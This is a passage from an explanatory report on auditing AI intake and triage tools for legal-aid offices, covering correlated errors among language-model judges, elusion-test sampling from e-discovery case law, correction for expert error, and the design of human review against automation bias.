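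The idea comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers who assess the same patients when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Hui and Walter (1980) did something similar for two diagnostic tests, using two populations with different rates of the disease. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains, the Dawid–Skene model estimates how common each answer is and a separate set of error rates for each judge. It therefore doesn't require the answers to be equally common, or a judge to be equally accurate on cases with different correct answers. But it assumes that, for cases with the same correct answer, one judge's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

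### When two classifiers share mistakes

Now suppose that all three classifiers are 80% accurate. If they made mistakes independently, any two of them would both be wrong on 4% of cases and would agree on 68%. But the first two learned from the same office's past decisions, and both are wrong on 11% of cases. They therefore agree on 82%. Each still agrees with the third on 68%, so:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 0.64

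| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 90% |
| Second | 80% | 90% |
| Third | 80% | 72.5% |

The method halves the apparent error rate of the two classifiers that share mistakes. It also makes the third look the worst, although an evaluator would most want to keep it because its independent mistakes make it the best check on the others. An evaluator can't detect the problem from the votes, because three independent classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 90% and 72.5% would produce exactly the same pattern.

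Extra classifiers can expose some shared mistakes because they add more equations than unknowns. But if every classifier makes the same error, such as wrongly labeling subtenants as ineligible, the method counts that error as correct.

Shared mistakes can also make the combined verdict on a single case wrong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three judges, two of which tend to vote alike. A method that assumes independence counts their two votes as separate evidence and, even with the correct error rates for each judge, picks the opposite answer to the one the best possible method would give. Collecting more votes may not help. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that more data can make an evaluation "more confidently wrong"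 if the method for combining votes is unsuitable.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if we drop the independence assumption and let models' errors depend on one another in any way, the models' votes are compatible with every possible share of eligible people, from 0% to 100%. Outside evidence of how accurate the models are narrows this range.

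Suppose a language model rereads the 6,000 declined files and marks 20% of them as eligible. Lawyers have checked it on similar files, and it recognises at least 80% of eligible people and at least 90% of ineligible people. By the bounds that Chen and colleagues derive, and ignoring chance variation, the true share of eligible people is then:

- at least (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 11%
- at most 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%.

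That is between 667 and 1,500 people, so the service's recall is between 71% and 84%. This range is much narrower than the original 37.5% to 100%, but the improvement depends entirely on the files that the lawyers checked.

### How often do language models share mistakes?

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree at least 81% of the time. Researchers therefore look at the cases that models get wrong.

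In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a measure that adjusts for chance agreement, Goel and colleagues found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models.

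Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key for others systematically inflated the scores of models less accurate than the first, because they shared some of the first model's mistakes.

Shared errors also reduce how much an evaluator can learn from a panel. A standard formula converts n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

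effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges count as ten if ρ is 0, but as one if ρ is 1, because they then all make mistakes on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to models that chose the better of two chatbot responses.

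| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last panel has the most accurate models, at 91% to 93%, and the strongest correlation. Its members made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Allowing for question difficulty barely changed the correlation on this dataset, so hard questions don't seem to explain much of it. Hossain and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

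In Kohli's experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence would predict fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a prediction of 99.99%. The Dawid–Skene model and other established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. (The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.)

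Of these tasks, the closest to legal triage is résumé scoring, which Kim and colleagues tested with 20 models. They simulated up to 20 employers, each of whom used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with only 0.3% if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable. Still, if neighbouring legal-aid offices bought different screening tools, a tenant whom one tool wrongly declined might well be declined by the others too.

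Agreement between models is some evidence that an answer is correct. Kohli's panel was right on 72% of all questions, but on 90.9% of those where its verdict was unanimous. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) reports that a majority vote of eleven models matched human labels well on simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In one test the vote did better than seven of the eleven models, which is helpful when nobody knows in advance which model is best.

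Disagreement is even more informative. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several altered versions of finance questions and scored how consistent the answers were. From the paper's counts, about 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones. But consistent answers were so much more common that they included 60% of all the errors. Comparing the two models' answers would have missed many of these errors too, because both models were consistently wrong on 159 questions, about 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

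### Four graders and one ranking

Agreement between models can look impressive, as it does in a legal benchmark called *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026). *Magis-Bench* contains 74 questions from eight Brazilian examinations for new judges, including 16 that ask for a complete civil or criminal judgment. Twenty-three language models answered the questions, and four AI graders (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) marked every answer out of 10.

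The graders ranked the models almost identically. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.984. Even the two graders that differed most put about 240 of the 253 pairs of models in the same order. Leaving out any one grader moved no model by more than two places.

This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on which of the four graders a researcher picks, but weaker evidence that the ranking is correct, partly because the models were easy to tell apart. They included leading commercial systems and a small open model, and their average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97. The graders also had an answer key in the examiners' official marking guides. A triage evaluator rarely has a guide that detailed for each applicant.

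The graders agreed less on the models' scores than on their ranking. GPT-5.1 gave the top model 6.45, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7.43. The top model was Gemini 3 Pro itself, but it also graded nearly all the others leniently. If the pass mark had been 6, GPT-5.1 would have passed three of the 23 models and Gemini 3 Pro five. An office deciding whether a system is safe to use needs accurate scores as well as an accurate ranking.

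Kendall's W would also stay the same if all four graders missed the same legal error and gave every model an extra point for it. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that "agreement is not the same as correctness" and that the graders might reward length or formality, or miss subtle mistakes of doctrine. In one check, GPT-5.2 wrote answers with access to the marking guides and scored 9.96 on average. This shows that the graders give high marks to answers that follow the guide, but not that they would mark down a plausible mistake. No human examiner marked any of the answers for comparison.

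The rankings are also based on averages over 74 questions, so two graders could disagree about many individual answers and still rank the models alike. Those disagreements matter to a tenant who is declined, because that decision depends on an individual answer.

### Deciding when to audit

All three signals can help an office decide when to have experts check its decisions, and where they should start.

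| Signal | Change that should prompt an audit | Files to read first |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | More refusals than usual have low scores | The least confident refusals |
| Inputs | A new kind of applicant appears, or a field is suddenly blank | Cases unlike those in the labelled set |
| Agreement | A second model disputes more refusals than usual | Refusals that the second model would reverse |

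The office should also audit after every change to its eligibility rules, because a program that still applies the old rules may not set off any of these alarms.

The second model should make different mistakes from the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. The small models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones, so an office that used one would get many false alarms.

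A month without alarms does not prove that the system works, because the program may be confidently making mistakes that the second model shares. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring on a small labelled sample how many errors are consistent before relying on consistency in a new field, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find the mistakes that judges share. In legal triage, that sample has to include randomly chosen refusals that were confident and undisputed, since none of the signals would prompt staff to open those files.

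## How many decisions must experts check?

Lawyers have argued for years over how many randomly chosen decisions experts must check, because each side in a lawsuit depends on the other to search its own files properly. Much of what they have worked out applies to legal triage.

### The search that found a fifth of the documents

The best-known evidence for checking what a search leaves behind comes from Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for chosen words, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company had used to defend a lawsuit. In *STAIRS Redux*, Blair (1996) recalled that the City of San Francisco was suing the builders of its new railway for $237 million over cost overruns, missed deadlines and poor performance, although Grossman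 and Cormack describe the documents as being about a train accident.

The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information. A paralegal turned each request into searches, and the lawyer graded the results as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The paralegal kept searching until the lawyer stated in writing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

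Blair and Maron then had to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the collection were relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have contained hardly any. They therefore drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers graded these samples without knowing that the documents hadn't come from their own search results.

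Recall on the 40 requests measured this way ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The other 11 requests served to check the method. The average of 20% is a maximum, because Blair and Maron did not count relevant documents outside the parts they sampled.

Blair and Maron also looked for signs that the lawyers had mistaken high precision for high recall. Searches that the lawyers accepted without revision averaged 85.4% precision, compared with 79% overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the lawyers ran the searches themselves on five requests, their recall averaged 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

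Salton (1986), a leading researcher on text retrieval, objected that such results were typical of working systems and even represented "a high-order of retrieval effectiveness". He may have been right about other systems, but that would make the problem more widespread. The lawyers still believed that their recall was almost four times as high as it was, and their opponents apparently believed it too. Blair recalls that the company persuaded the city that it had better control of the documents, which was one reason the city settled.

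### The elusion test

Lawyers now usually sample from everything that a search discarded. In an elusion test, the evaluator draws a simple random sample of the discarded items, and experts decide which sampled items the search should have selected. The share of the sample that should have been selected is an estimate of the elusion rate.

Suppose experts check 200 of the 6,000 people whom the hypothetical legal-aid service declined, and find that 8 of the refusals were wrong. The estimated elusion rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.0% to 7.7%. At 4%, the service wrongly declined about 240 eligible people. It accepted 3,600, so its estimated recall is 3,600 out of 3,840, or about 94%.

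| | Elusion rate | Eligible people declined | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 2.0% | 122 | 97% |
| Estimate | 4.0% | 240 | 94% |
| High end of the interval | 7.7% | 462 | 89% |

Checking one refusal in 30 has removed most of the original uncertainty, which ran from 37.5% to 100%.

An office can work out roughly how many decisions to check before it starts. If it expects an error rate of p and wants a margin of error of d on either side, the usual formula is:

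n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

The 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the multiplier for 95% confidence. For an expected rate of 4% and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 370. The formula doesn't include the total number of refusals because that number hardly matters unless the sample is a large share of it. A sample of 200 from 600,000 refusals would give almost the same interval as a sample of 200 from 6,000.

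Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. If the experts checked 800 refusals and found 32 wrong, the range for recall would narrow from 89–97% to 91–95%.

Experts may also find no mistakes, which doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, under which they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n if none of n sampled decisions is wrong. That limit is about 2% for a sample of 150 and about 1% for a sample of 300.

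### When 2% is too many

Suppose the service also uses its program to flag urgent cases. The program flags 300 of the 10,000 applicants, and 200 of those 300 really have urgent cases. Experts check 150 of the 9,700 unflagged cases and find none that are urgent, so a manager reports that fewer than 2% of the unflagged cases are urgent.

The report is accurate, but 2% of 9,700 people is 194. If the true rate were that high, recall would be 200 / (200 + 194), or 51%. The program could be missing almost half of the urgent cases even if a check of 150 decisions found no misses.

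The number of checks needed depends on how many mistakes the office can tolerate and the size of the group that contains them. The next table compares the two tasks for an office that wants to show that recall is at least 90%.

| | Finding eligible people | Finding urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving cases found | 3,600 | 200 |
| Cases passed over | 6,000 | 9,700 |
| Most that the program can miss | 400 | 22 |
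| As a share of the cases passed over | 6.7% | 0.23% |
| Clean sample needed | 45 | about 1,300 |

Lawsuits present the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 500,000 documents. An early sample suggests that 2% of them, or 10,000, are responsive. A program selects 8,500 documents and discards the rest. Reviewers sample 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 that are responsive, an elusion rate of only 0.67%. At that rate, the program missed about 3,290 of the estimated 10,000 responsive documents, so its recall is about 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 83%.

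Ahmadia and colleagues say the interval has to be this wide when responsive documents are rare, but some of the width comes from their method. They treat the total of 10,000 responsive documents as certain, so each extra missed document implies one fewer found. At the low end of the interval, only 4,100 of the 8,500 selected documents would be responsive, a precision of 48%. Experts could test that by checking a sample of the selected documents. If precision turned out to be 79%, as the central estimate implies, recall would be between 53% and 80%.

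To estimate recall to within five percentage points, a sample must contain about 385 responsive documents. Lawyers often cite 385 as the size of the whole sample. The formula gives roughly that figure for a proportion of 50%, but recall is a share of the responsive documents, so only those count toward the 385. If 2% of a collection is responsive, the random sample must have about 19,250 documents.

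### Sampling some groups more heavily

Stratified sampling divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and samples each group separately. The service could divide its 6,000 refusals into 600 that a second model classifies differently and 5,400 that it classifies the same way, and have experts check 100 from each group.

| Group | Refusals | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
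| Disputed | 600 | 100 | 22 | 132 |
| Undisputed | 5,400 | 100 | 2 | 108 |
| All | 6,000 | 200 | 24 | 240 |

Experts found mistakes in 24 of the 200 sampled refusals, 22 of them disputed and 2 undisputed. This 12% rate overstates the elusion rate because disputed refusals make up half the sample but only a tenth of all refusals. Reweighting corrects for this by counting each disputed refusal in the sample as 6 refusals and each undisputed one as 54. The estimated number of mistaken refusals is 22 × 6 + 2 × 54 = 240, or 4% of the 6,000.

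This sample turns up 24 people whom the office can now help, three times as many as the simple random sample did. But the estimate is hardly more precise, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points instead of 2.7, because half the checks went to a small group. Checking 50 disputed and 150 undisputed refusals would cut the margin to about 2.3 points but would probably uncover only 14 mistakes. The office has to decide whether it cares more about finding mistakes or measuring how common they are.

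Stratification is also useful for measuring errors in a small group. If 300 of the declined applicants speak little English, a simple random sample of 200 refusals would include about 10 of them. Even if all 10 refusals were correct, the error rate for that group could be as high as 26%.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single random sample of the whole collection for most lawsuits, arguing that courts judge a production of documents as a whole. In their example, a collection has a million documents, some read by people, some ranked by a learning program and some classified by a language model. A sample of 1,600 contains 400 responsive documents, of which the combined process found 350, a recall of 87.5%. They conclude that the process "performed well across all three methods", but an overall figure cannot show that. If the language model had classified 80 of the 400 responsive documents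 and missed 40, its recall would be 50%, and the combined recall of the other two methods would be 97%.

An overall figure may be enough for a judge ruling on the whole production, but a legal-aid office also needs to know whether its program fails a particular group of tenants.

### Decisions left out of the sample

Reweighting cannot help if nobody samples a group at all. Neal (2024), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, found such a gap when he was Britain's chief inspector of borders and immigration. The Home Office was trying to clear a large backlog of asylum claims by the end of 2023. Its own rules required staff to check a random 3.5% of decisions. It missed that target in every month from November 2022 to September 2023, when a manager told inspectors that the rate was 1.67%. (The department replied that some teams, including children's casework, had met the target in some months.)

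A smaller random sample only makes an estimate less precise, but Neal found a more serious problem with withdrawn claims. Between June 2022 and October 2023, 22% of the decisions were withdrawals. Either the claimant had asked to withdraw, or the Home Office had inferred a withdrawal from, for example, a missed interview. These withdrawals counted towards clearing the backlog, yet over roughly a year the Home Office recorded formal quality assurance on only one.

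It had reason to check more. In February 2023, an internal review found that 25 of 26 withdrawals requested by claimants were satisfactory, but 28 of 49 inferred by officials were unsatisfactory. In four cases, officials had produced the interview invitation and the letter about failing to attend on the same day. An unsatisfactory withdrawal may only mean that officials failed to follow a procedure. The review was also targeted, so its 57% failure rate may not apply to all inferred withdrawals, but it was still a strong reason to sample them.

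Suppose withdrawals are 22% of all decisions, and an audit that leaves them out finds that 10% of the rest are wrong. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 7.8%, if every withdrawal is correct, to 29.8%, if every one is wrong. More checks on the other decisions would not narrow that range.

Staff under pressure to close cases may also put more of them in a category that nobody checks. One manager told Neal's inspectors, "If we took a beat, some of these cases would not be withdrawals."

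A legal aid sample could have similar gaps if it leaves out applications marked incomplete, people referred elsewhere and people who abandon the interview. An evaluator should therefore start with everyone who contacted the office and account for each of these groups before drawing the sample.

In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation (2025), a federal case in New Jersey, both sides accepted that the document-review program needed validation but disagreed about which documents the validation should cover. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend sampling all the documents that went through review. That sample would miss any responsive documents that lawyers had removed beforehand by keyword searching, a method that failed badly in Blair and Maron's experiment.

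### When the experts make mistakes

The elusion test assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct, but experts make mistakes. Because wrong refusals are rare, even a few correct refusals marked as wrong can distort the estimate.

Two figures describe an expert's accuracy here. Sensitivity is the share of wrong refusals that she recognises as wrong. Specificity is the share of correct refusals that she confirms as correct. If t is the true error rate, the rate she reports will be:

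observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

t = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the experts who checked the 200 refusals have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. They would report an error rate of 3% even if every refusal were correct. They reported 4%, so the corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.77, or about 1.3%. Of the 8 refusals that they called wrong, probably only 2 were wrong.

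The result depends heavily on the assumed accuracy, as the next table shows for the same observed rate of 4%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected elusion rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 1.3% | 98% |
| 80% | 99% | 3.8% | 94% |
| 80% | 100% | 5.0% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 8.0% | 88% |

Chance variation adds to this. With 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, correcting both ends of the original interval gives an elusion rate between zero and about 6%. (The low end comes out slightly negative, which is impossible, so the evaluator treats it as zero.)

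The effect can be even larger when deserving cases are rarer. In the example with 500,000 documents, reviewers found 10 responsive documents among 1,500 discarded ones. If they wrongly marked just 1 in 200 non-responsive documents as responsive, seven or eight of those 10 would be false alarms. Recall would then be about 92% instead of 67%, assuming they overlooked nothing.

To use the correction, an office has to measure its experts' accuracy, for example by having a senior panel decide some of the same cases. Distinguishing a specificity of 97% from one of 99% takes several hundred correct refusals, which is more work than the original audit. With less work, the panel could re-examine all 8 refusals that the experts called wrong, to find false alarms, and a random sample of the 192 that they confirmed, to find oversights.

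Re-examining only the first group would bias the result, as in the Missouri and Oregon tests. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest something close to this, in which reviewers first label the sample without seeing the original decisions, then review every conflict with the original decision in front of them and may change their minds. If the experts changed their verdict on 4 of the 8 refusals, estimated recall would rise from 94% to 97%. However, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend logging every changed verdict, so an office can at least publish the results from before and after the second look.

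### Blind samples in court

Experts may also judge a sample more strictly than the original reviewers did. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes an example from an Irish lawsuit. The administrators of a failed insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion and had to search more than 300 million documents. They wanted to use continuous active learning, the document-review method that Grossman and Cormack trademarked. To persuade the court that the method was as good as commercial software, they spent about €3 million on tests between January 2021 and September 2022.

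Harbison and colleagues report that the system performed significantly better than a leading commercial rival. Its inventors helped to run the tests, so that result needs independent confirmation. But the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problems it found with validation. Pairs of experienced barristers agreed on between 56% and 97% of the documents they shared, depending on the review. Recall calculated from elusion tests proved "highly unreliable".

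They blame the reviewers' incentives. A reviewer who knows that a document comes from the discarded pile also knows that calling it relevant will lower the team's recall. Consciously or not, she may apply a stricter standard than the team used in the main review. The paper describes this behaviour but does not measure it. If strict experts recognised only 4 of the 8 wrong refusals in the running example, estimated recall would rise to 97%. Harbison and colleagues found that tests based on a confusion matrix, a table comparing a system's decisions with the experts', were also flawed but considerably more reliable.

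A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, an American case about the price of chicken, set out a way to remove much of this incentive. Grossman was the special master, an expert whom the court had appointed to help with the documents. Under the order, a party that used a learning program had to draw 3,000 documents at random from three groups:

1. 500 documents that its reviewers had marked responsive.
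2. 500 documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive.
3. 2,000 documents that nobody had read, because the program had ranked them too low.

The party then mixed the documents together and gave them to an expert on the case, who could not see which group a document came from or how anyone had labelled it. She therefore couldn't tell whether calling a document responsive would raise or lower the estimate of recall.

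Suppose the three groups contain 100,000, 150,000 and 750,000 documents, and the expert finds 400, 25 and 20 responsive ones in the respective samples.

| Group | Documents | Share responsive | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 80% | 80,000 |
| Marked non-responsive | 150,000 | 5% | 7,500 |
| Never read | 750,000 | 1% | 7,500 |

Recall is 80,000 / 95,000, or 84%. Human reviewers had already seen half of the missed documents, so an elusion test of only the unread documents would not have counted them. The same design would suit a legal-aid office where staff review some of the program's recommendations. The office would sample accepted applicants, applicants whom staff declined, and applicants whom the program declined without human review.

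The order described recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but did not make that range a pass mark. The decision also depended on how many documents the review had missed and what was in them. An office testing a triage system should likewise read the cases behind an error rate, because missing ten people who face eviction this week is worse than missing ten who want advice about a deposit.

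Reading the missed cases may also reveal a pattern that a random sample is too small to catch. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), a search for an extra term in the discarded documents cast doubt on an elusion test. This can happen even when the test was done correctly. If 60 important emails are among 900,000 discarded documents, a random sample of 1,500 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Searching for a suspected type of mistake, such as refusals of subtenants, is a useful addition to random sampling.

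### Validating document review by language models

A language model can start classifying documents without labelled examples, using only a written prompt that describes what to look for. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, argue that the same sampling methods apply. They acknowledge that no court has yet ruled specifically on generative AI in document review.

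They recommend two rounds of testing. Lawyers first refine the prompt on a small set of documents, then test it on a fresh random sample before running it on the whole collection. At the end, lawyers use a second sample to check the final production, because documents may have arrived late and lawyers may have changed some of the model's decisions. They also advise testing again if anyone changes the prompt or the underlying model. The person who writes the prompt should not see the test documents.

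This is also good advice for an intake program. The early test is especially useful because it can stop a bad program before it turns anyone away. But as Ahmadia and colleagues say, the suggested sample of about 1,000 documents is enough only if responsive documents are fairly common. If 2% are responsive, the sample would contain about 20. A model that found 16 of them would have an estimated recall of 80%, with an interval from 58% to 92%.

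If a prompt fails and the lawyers rewrite it to fix the errors they saw, testing it again on the same documents will make it look more accurate than it is. They need a new sample for each test, which adds to the number of decisions they must check.

The opposing side also needs enough information to judge the result. In the *Uber* passenger-assault litigation (2024), the company agreed to disclose its recall but disputed whether it had to disclose the numbers behind it. Those numbers determine how precise the estimate is. A recall of 80% could come from finding 8 of 10 responsive documents, with an interval from 49% to 94%, or from finding 320 of 400, with an interval from 76% to 84%.

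### How much checking is worth the cost?

In American federal courts, the search for documents must be proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Ahmadia and colleagues apply the same test to validation. They argue that a major patent case may justify a higher recall target than a routine employment dispute, and that the parties may sensibly accept a disappointing result if improving it would cost too much.

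The case against demanding perfection is strong, but it mainly concerns how much more searching to do after a test. Review made up about 73% of the cost of producing documents in a 2012 RAND Corporation survey, and finding the last few responsive documents can require reading thousands of others. The test itself is often cheap by comparison. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), handling about 322,500 documents cost $791,700, or roughly $2.45 each. At that price, a sample of 3,000 would cost about $7,400. Even if an expert's time cost ten times as much per document, the sample would add only about 9% to the bill.

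Checks take up a larger share of a legal-aid office's budget. At 20 to 30 minutes per interview, checking 200 refusals would take 67 to 100 hours that staff could otherwise spend on clients. The checks would also help some people directly, since the office could reopen the cases of the 8 applicants it wrongly declined. The office would spend 8 to 12 hours on interviews for each eligible person it found.

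A larger sample is worthwhile only if it could change what the office does. Suppose the managers have decided to withdraw the program if recall is below 85%. The first 200 checks put recall between 89% and 97%, so another 600 would probably not affect the decision. If the threshold were 92%, the first sample would be inconclusive and a larger one might be justified. Managers should set the threshold, and the rule for extending the sample, before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop as soon as the figures look good.

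The office should set separate thresholds for cases where a mistake does more harm. It might accept a 10% chance of missing an eligible person who wants help with a deposit, but not of missing a tenant whose eviction is on Friday. In the earlier example, the office needed about 1,300 checks with no mistakes found to show, by the rule of three, that the program finds at least 90% of urgent cases. An office that cannot do that many could have staff look briefly at every application that mentions a court date, and check a random sample of the rest.

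Proportionality also depends on who has to prove that something is wrong. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the parties disputed whether the drug company had to run an elusion test or the city had to identify gaps in what it had received. The judge required the test. That seems right, because the city could not see the documents the company had excluded.

A tenant who is refused help is in a weaker position than the city was. She cannot see the other refusals, has no lawyer to demand a test, and may not know that a program was involved. An office that decides for itself how much checking is proportionate should therefore publish how many refusals it sampled, how many of those were wrong, and which groups it left out.

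## How should human review be designed so that it catches errors?

In most human review of triage systems, a caseworker sees each recommendation as it arrives and accepts or overrides it. In an audit, experts instead check a sample of finished decisions. Caseworker review corrects some individual mistakes, but the record of overrides is a poor measure of how well the system performs, because the number of mistakes that staff correct depends on how carefully they look.

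### What an override rate can hide

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, and the staff of each office override 20.

| | Wrong recommendations | Overridden | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, attentive staff | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Poor system, inattentive staff | 200 | 20 | 180 |

Both offices report an override rate of 2%, but the second has 36 times as many uncorrected mistakes. The table assumes that every override is right. If staff also override some correct recommendations, the formula is:

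override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

An office can't work out the system's error rate from the override rate alone. It also needs to know what share of the system's mistakes its staff catch and how often they override correct outputs, and routine review measures neither.

The Superior Court of Los Angeles provides a real example, though its staff were checking creditors' paperwork, not a machine's advice. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors, most of whom never respond, and then ask the court for a default judgment. Court staff check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined a random sample of just over 90 requests. The court had rejected none of them, yet six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment,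 such as a claim filed too late. The rejection rate alone would have given the false impression that the paperwork was sound.

Frequent agreement with a tool doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive. In one trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, judges followed the recommendations of the PSA, a bail tool, 70% of the time. Some of them would have made the same decisions without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) accounts for this by modelling a judge's "responsiveness", the probability that she follows the recommendation regardless of her own judgment. If her own judgment would match the tool in 60% of cases and she agrees with it in 70%, then her responsiveness r satisfies 0.70 = r + (1 − r) × 0.60, so r is 25%. An evaluator can measure how often judges would agree with the tool on their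 own only by having them decide some cases without seeing the recommendation.

The same paper models the possibility that judges become more responsive to recommendations as more of their cases carry one. This is not an experimental finding. If the model is right, a pilot that adds recommendations to half the cases will understate how closely staff follow them once every case has one.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

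Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, as when a caseworker clicks "accept" without opening the file. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen, can affect even a caseworker who opens the file. If Maria Lopez's application arrives under the heading "Decline: over income limit", the caseworker will probably look for her income first, and may stop at a figure that seems too high. Without the heading, the caseworker might have read on and noticed that Maria has two children, which raises the limit.

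Reviewers also miss mistakes because they rarely find any. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each picture, decide sooner that nothing is there and become more reluctant to report a target. Reviewers of refusals face similar odds. If 4% of refusals are wrong, a reviewer has a 36% chance of reading 25 in a row that contain no mistakes.

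Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people who rarely see a target get used to answering quickly, and they found that misses fell when people could correct a hasty answer. Wolfe's group tested seven other remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that helped was interrupting the ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were common and the searchers learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms. An office that reviews refusals can probably accept that, since a false alarm means only a second look at a file, while somebody may lose her home because of a miss.

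All these experiments used pictures, in which a target is either present or absent. Legal files require more judgment, and rarity might have the opposite effect there. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues had volunteers assess research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, the volunteers began to reject ones they would have accepted earlier. An office therefore has to measure how many wrong refusals its staff miss, rather than assume that they miss 30%.

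### A trial with law students

Evidence from legal settings is limited. *Man and machine* cites an earlier review in which more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The default-judgment project is one of the few recent trials that measured both speed and accuracy on a realistic legal task.

Worledge and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that reads a debt-collection file, reports whether the file meets each of seven requirements, and quotes the passages that support its answer. The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and gave each student 12 real cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. They randomly assigned students to work with or without the assistant. The reference label for each requirement was the majority verdict of three research assistants.

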